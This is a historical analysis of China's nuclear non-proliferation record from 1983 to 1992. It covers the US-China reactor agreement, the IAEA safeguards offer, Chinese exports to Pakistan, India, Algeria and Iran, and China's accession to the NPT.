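Initialling settled the agreement's text but did not bind either government. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that Chinese scientists had visited Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, and the administration held the agreement back while it asked Beijing for firmer assurances. Zhao restated his policy to the Chinese legislature. In September 1984 Jiang Xinxiong, the minister of nuclear industry, told the IAEA's General Conference that China would "request the recipient countries to accept safeguards" on its exports. He also promised that China would use its own nuclear imports only for peaceful purposes.

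In January 1985, Vice Premier Li Peng closed the gap in Zhao's wording by telling the state news agency that China "has no intention, either at present or in the future," of helping non-nuclear countries develop nuclear weapons.

Washington still wanted something more specific on Pakistan. In the spring of 1985 Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador for non-proliferation, took Beijing a document called a "Summary of Discussions", setting out the American understanding of what China had promised. It reportedly stated that China would not assist Pakistan's weapons programme in any way. Chinese officials refused to sign it. Kennedy said they had agreed to its contents orally, but the Chinese government has never publicly acknowledged them.

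If China had signed that document, the United States could have used it as a standard for accusing China of a breach, and China would have come close to admitting that the assistance existed. Beijing had settled instead for general statements that its own leaders worded and could interpret. This suited both governments, since the Reagan administration could tell Congress that it had assurances and China could deny that it had given in to American demands.

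Li Peng and the US energy secretary, John Herrington, signed the nuclear cooperation agreement on 23 July 1985, during a visit to Washington by China's president, Li Xiannian. It was the first such agreement with a communist country, and Reagan sent it to Congress the next day.

Reagan's own officials knew that the agreement had weaknesses. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, recommended it but told Reagan that the Chinese had "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on what the United States supplied. The text barred China from using American material or equipment for weapons or any other military purpose. To check compliance, it provided for exchanges of information and visits by American officials, on terms that the two sides would settle later. Thomas Roberts, the acting chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thought that the agreement met the legal requirements,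 but he doubted that some of the Chinese assurances were adequate and would have preferred a clear statement of the American right to refuse reprocessing.

### The conditions that Congress set

Kan and Holt recount that Stephen Solarz and Edward Markey disagreed in the House of Representatives about whether such an inducement was worth offering. Solarz asked what the United States would lose if China broke its word. China already had nuclear weapons and could help other countries build them with or without American reactors, so he thought an agreement that gave it a reason to stop could only help.

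Markey answered that relaxing American standards for China would set a damaging example, because Washington could then hardly hold Pakistan, India or South Africa to them. He pointed out that even Britain, a nuclear-weapon state and America's closest ally, had accepted safeguards on its imports from the United States. In his view, Congress had to choose between a non-proliferation policy and "a policy of selective proliferation".

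Solarz was probably right that American reactors would add little to China's ability to spread weapons. But his argument assumed that the United States could withdraw the reward if China misbehaved, which is difficult once companies have contracts and half-built plants. Congress dealt with this problem by approving the agreement and withholding the exports.

*Public Law 99-183*, which Reagan signed on 16 December 1985, barred licences to export nuclear material, facilities or components to China under the agreement until the president had made three certifications. He had to certify that the visits and exchanges of information were an effective means of ensuring peaceful use; that China had provided further information about its non-proliferation policies and was not violating the American law against nuclear exports to countries that help others acquire nuclear weapons; and that the promise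 to consider Chinese requests for reprocessing "favorably" did not oblige the United States to approve them. Congress then had thirty days of continuous session to examine the certification, and the president had to submit a separate report on China's record.

The agreement took effect on 30 December 1985, but Reagan never made the certification, so American companies could not sell reactors under it. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and added further conditions. President Clinton sent the certifications in January 1998 (Clinton 1998, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*), and licensing became possible that March. China had given its promises between 1983 and 1985, so it waited more than twelve years for access to American reactors.

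### The offer to open civilian plants

China made another concession on 24 September 1985, while Congress was still holding hearings on the agreement. Its delegate Zhou Ping told the IAEA's General Conference that China would "voluntarily offer to place some of its civilian nuclear installations under IAEA safeguards". The announcement surprised the delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to make such an offer. IAEA inspectors had visited a Soviet plant for the first time only a month earlier.

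The timing is consistent with American influence. In December 1983 three US senators had written to Shultz that an agreement should include a Chinese commitment to open its civilian nuclear activities to the IAEA on the same terms as the United States. But the Soviet decision had left China as the only exception among the nuclear powers, which was awkward for a government that accused the superpowers of discrimination. Western diplomats in Vienna thought that China wanted to increase foreign confidence in its nuclear power programme, an aim that applied to European and Japanese suppliers as well as American ones.

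China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents both IAEA membership and the 1985 offer as steps China took to help prevent proliferation. The ministry says China offered to open "its civilian nuclear facilities", leaving out Zhou's word "some", which mattered a great deal in the agreement that followed.

China and the IAEA signed the agreement on 20 September 1988, and it entered into force on 18 September 1989. Under the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China gives the agency a list of civilian plants and may add or remove plants as it sees fit. The IAEA chooses which listed plants to inspect.

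In a non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the NPT, inspectors try to establish that no nuclear material has gone into a bomb. They could not have that aim in China, where making bombs was legal. According to the preamble of China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, its purpose is "necessarily different" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, and its main rules differ accordingly.

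| | China under the 1988 agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nuclear material in civilian plants that China lists | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
| Choice of plants | The IAEA selects from China's list | The state cannot leave any plant with such material out |
| Removing material from safeguards | China gives notice, and safeguards on that material end | Never for weapons; other exemptions need arrangements with the IAEA |
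| Ending the agreement | Six months' notice by either side, after consultation | In force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT |

Inspections at the selected plants gave the outside world no information about China's weapons plants, but they were rigorous. China had to keep accounts of the material at the selected plants, and inspectors could take their own measurements to check them. China could object to individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals hindered the work, the Director General would take the matter to the agency's board. If the board found that the IAEA could not verify the material and China did not correct this, the board could report China as it would any other state.

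The agreement was also useful for buying reactors, because China could satisfy a foreign supplier that required safeguards on nuclear material in China without negotiating a new arrangement with the IAEA for each sale. At China's request, the IAEA could apply the safeguards under this agreement, either to the supplied material or to an equivalent amount of other material. If China or the agency later ended the agreement, inspections of that material could continue at China's request.

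The preamble also includes China's promises of 1983 to 1985, among them its statement that it would require safeguards on its exports. The French text uses *exigerait*, "would require", which is stronger than "request" in the English version of Jiang's speech, though the difference may come from translation. A preamble creates no duty by itself, but this one put into a treaty what China had declined to sign for the United States. By then China had also begun to act on the promise. In September 1987 Chile and the IAEA concluded an agreement to place Chinese-supplied nuclear material under safeguards, according to the title of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 September 1987*.

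### How much of this the United States caused

American pressure explains the wording of China's promises better than it explains China's decision to join the IAEA. Zhao's toast, Li Peng's statement about the future and the private explanations were responses to American questions, and several came within months of an American objection. Medeiros found no other government that pressed China so persistently on these points.

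The decision to join the IAEA is different, because Britain and France also made membership a condition of their own nuclear agreements with China. Medeiros replies that they were following the American lead. Even so, China would have met the same condition in Paris and London if it had never spoken to Westinghouse. In 1986 China ordered its first large foreign reactors, for the Daya Bay power station near Hong Kong, from the French company Framatome. France, like China, had not joined the NPT, and no one in Paris required the certifications that Congress had demanded of Reagan.

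Japan's agreement with China is harder to attribute to American leadership. In July 1985, China signed its agreement with the United States but refused IAEA safeguards on American supplies. That same month, it accepted them on Japanese equipment, including on-site inspections. The CIA noted that China had never before agreed to such safeguards with a major supplier. One likely reason the United States settled for less is that its law did not require IAEA safeguards on exports to a nuclear-weapon state, so American negotiators could concede them and still have an agreement to submit. Japan, however, reportedly failed to obtain a Chinese commitment to return material and technology after any misuse.

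Medeiros reports but rejects a domestic explanation by the political scientist Hu Weixing, who argued that the pressure for better export controls came from China's own nuclear industry, which wanted foreign reactor technology. Medeiros objects that the industry also earned foreign currency from its exports and kept looking for customers after China joined the IAEA. But an industry with tens of thousands of workers to keep employed could have wanted both reactor technology and export customers. Hu's argument is also more compatible with the inducement view than Medeiros suggests, because an offer of reactors can only work if somebody in Beijing wants them enough to argue for the concessions.

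Medeiros cautiously rates American influence on China's entry into the IAEA, and on its acceptance of non-proliferation principles in the early 1980s, as supportive. He reasons that membership was already a normal condition of nuclear trade, so the American demand probably affected when China joined. Elsewhere in the thesis, he writes that US diplomacy caused some key changes, "especially in the early 1980s", which would make its influence major by his definitions. The lower rating fits the evidence better, because French and British suppliers were asking for the same thing and China would probably have joined within a few years without the American demand.

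The voluntary offer agreement is a further test of this view, because China completed it after the American reward had become less likely. By September 1988 the reactor agreement had gone unused for almost three years. When the safeguards agreement entered into force a year later, Congress was already considering sanctions over Tiananmen that would suspend nuclear cooperation. If China had made its promises only to get American reactors, it had good reason not to complete the agreement. But China may still have hoped for a presidential certification, and it needed the confidence of its other suppliers. It was also giving up very little, since it could remove any plant from the list.

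## Whether membership changed Chinese exports and testing

Around the time it joined the IAEA in January 1984, China promised that the agency's safeguards would apply to all its nuclear exports. If membership persuaded Chinese officials that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, sales without safeguards should have become rarer, including those that foreigners were unlikely to notice. If China wanted only credit or reactors, such sales should have ended only where other governments could see them.

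| Recipient | What China supplied or agreed to supply | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Uranium and about 10 tons of heavy water, 1981; about 50 tons of heavy water, 1982 | None |
| South Africa | Two lots of low-enriched uranium, 60 tons in all, arranged in 1981; by Medeiros's account, also 60 tons of heavy water | None |
| India | Heavy water: 60 tons in 1982–83, 65 tons in 1984, 17 tons in 1987 | None |
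| Brazil | 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 3 and 20 per cent, 1984 | None |
| Pakistan | A bomb design and weapon-grade uranium, early 1980s | None |
| Algeria | Research reactor, agreed in 1983 and built from about 1988 | None until 1992 |
| Iran | Very small research reactors and an isotope separator, late 1980s to 1991 | IAEA |
| Pakistan | 300-megawatt power reactor, agreed by January 1990 | IAEA |

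### Sales through a German broker

China began selling nuclear materials abroad in 1981, and the CIA thought it did so mainly to earn hard currency. Many of the early deals went through Alfred Hempel, a West German dealer. *Bombs from Beijing* reconstructs these deals from German audits and diplomatic papers. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, published the report in 1991 to argue for trade penalties against China, so its conclusions warrant more caution than its shipping figures.

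In May 1981 American officials warned West Germany that a Chinese state company had sold Hempel uranium and heavy water bound for Argentina. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium for bombs. The British blocked the cargo in Hong Kong, and Luxembourg stopped it at the country's airport, but in June Air France flew about ten tons of the heavy water through Paris to Buenos Aires. When German diplomats asked for an explanation, Assistant Foreign Minister Song Zhiguang said that Hempel had guaranteed a West German end user for the uranium. He admitted that several countries had since told Beijing that the uranium was in Argentina.

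French diplomats made their own inquiries and concluded that Beijing had "no real policy and specialists", and that each department was seeking foreign exchange in its own way. That explanation is believable for the summer of 1981 but less convincing for 1982, when Hempel sent Argentina roughly 50 more tons of Chinese heavy water after Song had learned what happened to the first shipment.

Hempel also arranged to send South Africa two 30-ton lots of Chinese low-enriched uranium, enough for two-thirds of the first fuel load at its new Koeberg power station. Washington had been withholding such fuel to press South Africa to join the NPT and open its nuclear plants to inspection, so the Chinese sale weakened its main means of pressure. Medeiros reports that China also sold South Africa 60 tons of heavy water without safeguards, which the Wisconsin Project does not mention.

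India gained more from this trade. In 1983 it needed 240 to 250 tons of heavy water to start its Madras-I reactor, and its own plants had produced no more than 180. Any other exporter would have insisted on inspections of the reactor that used its water. With 60 tons from China, India could start the reactor without inspections and use the plutonium for any purpose. The Chinese water therefore gave India a large new source of plutonium. The Wisconsin Project calls it decisive for India's ability to build an arsenal, but that goes too far, because India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

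The group's own figures show that Argentina was also a buyer, which weakens its further argument that China must have known where the water was going because only India needed such quantities. Still, Chinese officials knew by August 1981 that they could not trust what Hempel told them about his customers, and they kept selling to him. In July 1984 his firm belonged to a consortium that expected to sign a deal to store European nuclear waste in China, which could have earned Beijing up to $6 billion, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

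Few of these buyers were Chinese allies, and India was a rival. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr 2013) summarises a secret estimate of January 1983, in which American intelligence agencies concluded that China was ignoring international standards for hard currency and other national aims, and was not trying to spread nuclear weapons. The agencies thought Pakistan might be an exception.

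### Aid to Pakistan and the visit to Kahuta

China directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. According to the 1983 estimate, China agreed verbally in 1974, the year of India's test, to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and in 1976 it made a hedged commitment to provide weapons technology. The analysts thought China might since have handed over a fairly complete package of design information for a proven weapon. By June 1983 the State Department's intelligence bureau had also concluded that the two countries were cooperating on material for bombs.

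Later accounts are more definite about what China supplied. American officials told the Wisconsin Project that China had given Pakistan the bomb design and weapon-grade uranium, reportedly enough for two bombs. The design was reportedly that of the fission device China launched on a missile in October 1966, in its fourth nuclear test. American weapons experts built a model of it about the size of a football, which officials showed to Pakistani diplomats to make clear how much the United States knew.

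Medeiros dates the transfer of the design and uranium to the early 1980s, so it probably preceded Premier Zhao Ziyang's White House toast of January 1984. The dispute over Kahuta mattered because it concerned what China was doing after the toast. Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines it had designed using information stolen from a Dutch consortium. International inspectors had no access to the plant.

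The newspaper reports that held up the reactor agreement in June 1984 concerned a visit by Chinese scientists to Kahuta. Senator Alan Cranston, drawing on a Pentagon agency's study, accused China of helping Pakistan develop its centrifuges. Administration officials told reporters that the evidence was inconclusive. The US ambassador in Beijing, Arthur Hummel, asked the Foreign Ministry for an explanation and further assurances, but the ministry refused. One Chinese official told the New York Times that the Americans could either believe China or not.

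China eventually explained that the scientists had gone to gather information under a long-standing programme of technical exchange. Chinese officials added privately that the visitors were of low rank and would not go again. Medeiros finds the information-gathering explanation plausible. Chinese scientists had much to learn at Kahuta, because China still enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older and less efficient method, and had decided in 1983 to develop centrifuges.

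The Chinese also had much to teach after two decades of enriching uranium for bombs, and Medeiros thinks they probably taught some of it. He suggests that Chinese leaders may not have seen these exchanges as proliferation, because even Western suppliers had only recently defined which technologies were sensitive. That might excuse discussing centrifuges at a civilian laboratory, but it is a weaker excuse for doing so at Kahuta, which was making material for a weapon whose design had come from China.

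The cooperation continued after the private assurance. In 1986, according to German justice officials, Pakistan cancelled an order with two German firms for about 50 grams of tritium, a gas that increases the power of a fission bomb, because China had offered it more cheaply. According to reports in 1989, China had also supplied magnets for the Kahuta centrifuges. Both claims are less well supported than the one about the bomb design. Medeiros judges that Chinese help continued on a smaller scale in the second half of the decade, when Pakistan already had what it most needed.

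### What the CIA could see in 1985

Elsewhere, Chinese practice did change. In October 1984 China and Brazil agreed to put all nuclear goods traded between them under IAEA safeguards, the first time China had accepted such a condition without exceptions. An agreement with Argentina followed in April 1985. Medeiros points out that China was now asking its customers to accept the safeguards it had refused to promise Washington in 1982.

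The CIA reviewed China's nuclear export record in December 1985, days before the House of Representatives approved the American reactor agreement. It knew of no Chinese nuclear transfers without safeguards that year. China had made some in 1984, apparently under contracts signed before it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. The CIA's main complaint was that China had not accepted any of the international guidelines for nuclear exporters or published its own.

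In 1974 the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers that belonged to the NPT, listed the goods that should trigger safeguards, including heavy water. The London guidelines of 1978, which France accepted although it was outside the treaty, added controls on resale and required the buyer to promise not to make explosives. China followed neither the list nor the guidelines, so an outsider who learned of a Chinese sale could not tell what conditions Beijing had attached or whether the seller had broken a rule.

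The CIA described its information as "fragmentary and often contradictory" and could not be sure that it knew of every deal or how each proposal had ended. The old contracts were open-ended, so it could not rule out further deliveries under them.

The heavy water shipments to India match this assessment closely. Hempel's firm moved 25 tons in April 1984, 20 in May and 20 in August, all after Zhao's toast, and the Wisconsin Project records none for 1985 or 1986. The 200 kilograms of enriched uranium for Brazil also date from 1984, before or close to the time of the new agreement. But in 1987 another 16.7 tons of heavy water went to India without safeguards. American officials had learned that Hempel was preparing the shipment and had told the Chinese government beforehand.

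The timing gives some support to the inducement explanation. China tightened its terms in 1984 and 1985, when it was seeking Washington's approval of the reactor agreement, and the last Indian shipment came after Congress had frozen that agreement. But China did not return to its earlier practice, since its sale to Chile that year was under safeguards. Membership may have helped by making safeguards a routine part of contracts, because the ministry could request them from an agency it now dealt with every week.

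### The reactor in the Algerian desert

In February 1983, seven months before it applied to join the IAEA, China agreed to build Algeria a heavy-water research reactor. Construction began around 1988 near Ain Oussera, south of Algiers. American satellites photographed the site early in 1991, and on 11 April the Washington Times reported that China was helping Algeria develop nuclear weapons.

The suspicion rested on several details. The site was remote and had no power lines, an anti-aircraft missile battery stood nearby, and Algeria had just expelled a British military attaché who was taking photographs in the area. The cooling towers looked big enough for a reactor of up to 50 megawatts, though China and Algeria said the reactor would be no more than 15. The Wisconsin Project estimated that a 15-megawatt reactor could make about 4.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two crude bombs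 every three years. The State Department calculated that a 50-megawatt reactor could make enough for at least one bomb a year.

Documents in Burr (2007), *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*, show that American military intelligence saw a weapons project in Algeria, while State Department analysts were unconvinced. The missile battery turned out to have been at the site only for about as long as the Gulf War lasted, and the reactor resembled one near Beijing, but the cooling towers remained unexplained. The Los Angeles Times' *China May Be Giving A-Arms Aid to Algeria* quoted Leonard Spector, a leading American proliferation expert, describing China as a supplier that "seems to be operating without restraint".

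A Foreign Ministry official in Beijing told reporters for Time's *China for Sale Tools of Destruction*, "We have never heard of that." On 30 April the ministry issued a detailed defence, saying that the question of safeguards had not arisen because China did not belong to the IAEA when it signed the reactor agreement with Algeria. The ministry also said that China had obtained Algeria's promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and that the reactor was too small to make weapons.

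This was legally correct, and China could have made a stronger claim, because IAEA membership would not have obliged it to require safeguards even on a new contract. But when it joined, China also promised that safeguards would apply to all its exports, and it built the reactor years later. The defence holds only if that promise excluded existing contracts. China had never said so publicly, although its deliveries in 1984 followed the same rule.

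Algeria and China gave way quickly. Algeria's ambassador in Washington said on 2 May that inspectors could visit once the reactor was complete. At the end of the month, a Chinese diplomat gave the State Department a paper on the reactor's purpose and fuel and said Beijing was urging Algeria to move fast. IAEA inspections began in 1992, and Algeria joined the NPT in 1995. Medeiros credits American pressure with this result and thinks the pressure may also have hastened new internal Chinese rules that gave the Foreign Ministry a say over large nuclear sales.

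The charge of secrecy also proved weaker than it had looked. China had not told the IAEA about the reactor, but it had apparently told the United States, the government most likely to object. Medeiros reports that Chinese officials had given a copy of the contract to Ambassador Richard Kennedy in late 1988. The New York Times reported in November 1991 that Kennedy had received papers on the deal, and implied that he had withheld them to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. But according to Burr, the declassified file shows that Kennedy sent the papers, which were in English, French and Chinese, to the State Department's intelligence bureau, which misplaced them until a search in March 1991.

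### Nuclear sales to Iran

Iran belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so China could sell to it without breaking any promise. The two governments signed a protocol on nuclear cooperation in June 1985. Over the next six years China helped Iran look for uranium, trained its specialists and agreed to supply several very small reactors. The US government conceded that none of these reactors could produce a significant amount of plutonium, but objected because Iranians could learn from them how to design a larger one.

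Iran also bought a more sensitive item from China, a small calutron, which separates isotopes with magnets. UN inspectors discovered in the summer of 1991 that Iraq had secretly used the same technique to enrich uranium, and the Iranian purchase became public a few months later. The Chinese machine could not make weapon-grade uranium as supplied, and Beijing said it was for producing medical isotopes.

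China damaged its case by lying about its nuclear sales to Iran. On 2 July 1991 Chen Guoqing, the press counsellor at its Washington embassy, wrote to the Washington Post that China had "struck no nuclear deals with Iran". Four months later the Foreign Ministry acknowledged contracts from 1989 and 1991 for the separator and a miniature reactor, and said it had asked the IAEA to apply safeguards before shipping them. The sales were lawful and open to inspection, so the denial gained China little and made its later, accurate account harder to believe.

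In 1992 China also agreed to sell Iran a 20-megawatt research reactor, large enough to raise concerns about plutonium production. That autumn a Chinese nuclear official said that China could not supply it "for technical reasons". Congress was about to vote on whether to attach conditions to China's normal trading status, and American officials said that Beijing had given up the sale to protect that status. The NPT allowed the sale, since safeguards would have covered this reactor as well, and China gave it up for the sake of its trade with the United States.

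### Nuclear tests, 1980 to 1992

China's weapons tests show much less outside influence. It carried out twelve between October 1980 and September 1992, compared with fifteen in the eight years after it took its UN seat. All but the first of the twelve were underground. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists two in 1984, one each in 1987 and 1988, and two in 1990. The September 1988 test had a yield of between one and five kilotons and reportedly involved a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. The August 1990 test may have reached 150 kilotons.

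The slower pace has simpler explanations than restraint, though restraint is possible. Underground tests take longer to prepare, the government was cutting military budgets, and the basic warhead designs were finished. China's testing also did not follow the trend elsewhere. In 1990, when the world total fell to its lowest in thirty years, China was the only country that tested more often than the year before, though it set off only two explosions, compared with eight by the United States and six by France.

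The government gave its plainest explanation for testing to its own citizens. In December 1985 several hundred students from Xinjiang, where China tests its nuclear weapons, marched through Beijing in what seems to have been the country's first public protest against nuclear arms. The Foreign Ministry replied that "a small number of nuclear tests" was necessary for China's security. Three months later Zhao promised to end atmospheric tests, the kind the students had marched against.

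China's diplomacy on nuclear testing changed more than its weapons programme did. In 1971 China voted against resolutions to suspend testing. In December 1990, when the General Assembly called for a comprehensive test ban, China abstained, while the United States and France voted against. Chinese diplomats may have learned from ten years in the Conference on Disarmament that opposing a ban in principle would hurt China, but there is no sign that China cancelled any tests as a result.

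On 21 May 1992, ten weeks after it joined the NPT, China set off the largest underground explosion in its history. Estimates of its yield range from about 650 kilotons to a megaton or more. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then committed to a limit of 150 kilotons, and Russia and France had suspended testing. China broke no obligation, because the NPT does not restrict tests by nuclear-weapon states. But the test suggests that China's government was not mainly seeking international approval, or it would have waited, and that it had not come to see testing as a danger, or it would not have built the device. China tested again that September.

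### Missile promises and the five-power talks

Missile exports are a useful comparison because China sold missiles without belonging to any body that regulated the trade. In 1987, seven Western governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, agreeing to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China did not help draft it. Chinese officials complained that it restricted the one kind of weapon in which their companies were competitive but ignored strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers and which could deliver a nuclear bomb at least as well.

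Chinese firms were then marketing two new missiles, the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, and the M-11, with a published range of 290. By mid-1988 Syria had made a down payment on the M-9, and a sale of the M-11 to Pakistan was under way. After President Bush's national security adviser visited Beijing in December 1989, China announced that, apart from a few missiles for Saudi Arabia, it had not sold "medium-range" missiles to the Middle East and did not plan to. China did not define "medium-range", and the statement did not cover Pakistan. In 1990 American intelligence detected an M-11 training missile and a launcher in Pakistan.

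Chinese leaders told an American envoy in May 1991 that they had sold Pakistan some short-range missiles, which they said fell below the regime's limits. The missile, the M-11, had a published range of 290 kilometres, and the limit was 300. American officials replied that a missile flies further with a lighter load. The published range assumed an 800-kilogram warhead, so with a 500-kilogram warhead the M-11 would exceed the limit. In June the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies and blocked exports of satellites and fast computers.

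Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November, the first senior American to make a public visit since the Tiananmen killings. After hours of argument over wording, he announced that China intended to observe the regime's guidelines and that he understood this to cover both missiles. China stated only that it "may consider" observing them. Washington asked for the promise in writing, received a confidential letter in February 1992, and lifted the sanctions.

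Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to the M-9 and M-11. He later wrote that Foreign Minister Qian Qichen had refused the words "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe", which Baker took as a hint that someone in the Chinese defence industry might cheat. Baker eventually acknowledged that the M-11 had probably never been part of the agreement. An American who took part in later negotiations writes in *China and Non-Proliferation* (The National Interest, 2003) that China sold M-11s to Pakistan in 1992. China is not known to have delivered any M-9s to Syria, so it may have kept its promise on the M-9, which both sides agreed was covered.

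China did join one set of talks on the arms trade. In July 1991, after the Gulf War, the five permanent members of the Security Council met in Paris and agreed to work out guidelines for arms sales to the Middle East and stricter controls on the technology of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In September 1992 President Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China regarded this as a breach of the 1982 communiqué, in which the United States had pledged to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. In response, China stopped attending the talks, and they did not resume.

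China's withdrawal from the talks broke no agreement. It was also a pointed response to the United States, which wanted to limit missile exports while selling F-16 strike aircraft to Taiwan, an island China claims. But arms for the Middle East had nothing to do with Taiwan, and China would have had reason to stay if it had thought the talks were making the region safer. Medeiros argues that Chinese leaders came to treat several of their non-proliferation promises as political commitments that depended on relations with Washington. China did not leave the IAEA or the NPT over the F-16s, and leaving either would have required formal notice and done China far more harm.

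### Bad faith, weak control or narrow interpretation

Critics in Congress saw these episodes as proof that Chinese promises were worthless. Beijing's defenders blamed companies that the government could not supervise, or said that China had kept to the letter of its commitments. Each view fits some of the cases.

Weak government control best explains the first sales. Medeiros found that in the early 1980s Chinese companies negotiated their own nuclear contracts, often with middlemen, and that the government imposed almost no conditions. After 1984 the Ministry of Nuclear Industry both earned money from exports and decided which to allow, without consulting the Foreign Ministry. Diplomats who denied a sale may therefore not have known about it. In the autumn of 1990 a British newspaper reported that a Chinese state company had sold Iraq lithium hydride, a chemical with uses in nuclear weapons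 and missile fuel, despite a UN embargo. Qian called the report groundless. A week later Chinese officials said the sale had taken place without the government's knowledge.

The heavy water that went to India in 1987 is harder to classify, but it seems to reflect indifference in Beijing more than helplessness or deceit. German auditors found that Hempel had paid his Chinese partners a bribe of 6,500 marks in April 1985, about $2,000 at the time. A bribe that small could influence an export clerk but hardly a national decision, which points to poor supervision. Yet Washington had warned Beijing about this shipment, and a government that took its promise seriously could have stopped 17 tons of a rare material that only its own nuclear industry produced.

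China's conduct over Algeria, the 1984 deliveries and the M-11 is consistent with narrow interpretation of its promises. In each case Chinese officials applied a general-sounding promise only as far as its words, dates or figures required. This frustrates negotiators, but it differs from cheating because an opponent who reads the text as carefully can predict it. China also observed the limits it acknowledged. It asked for safeguards on what it sold to Iran, and it helped bring in inspectors once the Algerian sale became public.

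The case that China acted in bad faith rests on its dealings with Pakistan. Companies looking for foreign exchange would not give away a tested bomb design, and only the top leadership could have released weapon-grade uranium. China had a strong motive, since a nuclear-armed Pakistan would tie down India without any Chinese troops. In January 1989 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that cooperation with Pakistan was "entirely for peaceful purposes", according to *China: Promises on Nonproliferation*, a list of Chinese statements that the Wisconsin Project adapted from a speech by the Republican congressman Benjamin Gilman. That was false as a description of the whole relationship. China probably also broke the promises it made from 1984 onwards, but the evidence for this, which concerns Kahuta, tritium and magnets, is later and thinner.

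Weak export control was also partly the government's choice. The exporters were few and state-owned, and the government could have published a list of controlled goods in 1984 if it had wanted its officials to enforce one. It issued its first public regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997, when it was trying to persuade President Clinton to allow the sale of American reactors to China.

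## Why China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

By 1985 Chinese leaders had promised most of what the NPT would have required of them, but they still refused to join it. Medeiros recounts that in 1968 the People's Daily had called the treaty "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states". The text, including the articles behind that complaint, was unchanged when China acceded in 1992, so either China's circumstances had changed or its government had come to see the treaty differently.

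### From private debate to accession

Medeiros dates the start of the debate to late 1987 or early 1988. Only a small circle of officials took part, and he reconstructed their discussions from interviews and the few published articles. China's new arms control specialists had noticed that their government rejected the treaty on ideological grounds even though it had already made similar promises elsewhere, so they thought China would give up nothing by joining.

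The parties to the NPT hold a review conference every five years. In August 1990 China sent diplomats to observe the fourth, the last before a 1995 meeting that would decide how long the treaty continued. Medeiros takes this as a sign that China was close to deciding to join. But sending observers did not commit China to joining, and it could have kept observing until 1995.

In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would leave China as the only declared nuclear power outside it. That month Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, a senior US State Department official, that they were "seriously considering" joining too. On 10 August Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China "had decided in principle to accede", according to a Japanese summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

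The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between sessions, approved the decision to join the treaty on 29 December 1991. China filed its accession in London on 9 March 1992 and became the 144th party, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, by the Chinese law professor Zhu (2019). It filed in Washington on 17 March, according to the US government's status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. France had announced its intention to join before China did, but did not accede until 3 August.

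### The statement China filed

China attached a five-point statement to its accession, and the American list reproduces it in translation. China said it was acceding to promote the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and in view of "the aspirations and demands of the large numbers of non-nuclear-weapon countries". It also said, much as Premier Zhao Ziyang had in 1984, that it did not advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation. It regarded non-proliferation as a step towards abolition and not an end in itself.

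Most of the statement concerned what other countries should do. China said that those with the largest nuclear arsenals should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and drastically reduce their arsenals. Their progress would create the conditions for a disarmament conference with all the nuclear-weapon states. China also wanted international agreements on no first use and on never attacking non-nuclear countries with nuclear weapons. It called for the withdrawal of nuclear weapons stationed abroad and an end to the arms race in space.

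Qiao Guanhua had made many of these demands in 1971, but the reasoning behind them had changed. Qiao had argued that nobody could expect threatened states to renounce the bomb while the superpowers kept theirs. In its 1992 statement, China said that substantial disarmament would allow proliferation to be checked "most effectively", which implies that other measures could do some good in the meantime. It did not call the treaty discriminatory, and it added that an effective non-proliferation regime would help eliminate nuclear weapons. Qiao had dismissed a similar argument, that limited treaties are first steps towards larger ones.

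Sha Zukang, in his interview with Heilmann, described China's accession document as a statement of reservations. In international law, a reservation excludes or alters a treaty provision for the state that makes it, and nothing in the document does so. A Foreign Ministry spokesman had said in August 1991 that China would attach no conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China was therefore bound by the treaty from the day it joined, whether or not its demands were met. In the 1970s, it would take part in disarmament only if similar demands were met.

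### The arguments that predate Tiananmen

Medeiros's first explanation is that the superpowers had begun to disarm. Chinese officials cited the joint US-Soviet statement of November 1985 that neither side could win a nuclear war, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the 1990 agreements on chemical weapons, nuclear testing and conventional forces in Europe. They also expected a treaty on long-range weapons to follow. These developments were especially important in winning the Chinese military's support. The debate in Beijing began at about the time the two powers signed the missile treaty, which fits this explanation.

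China's account is most convincing here because it explains how the government could change its policy and still keep its principles. The superpowers had not met the terms that Huang Hua set in 1982, but those terms applied to reductions in China's own arsenal. The NPT did not require such reductions, so China could reasonably apply a lower standard to joining it.

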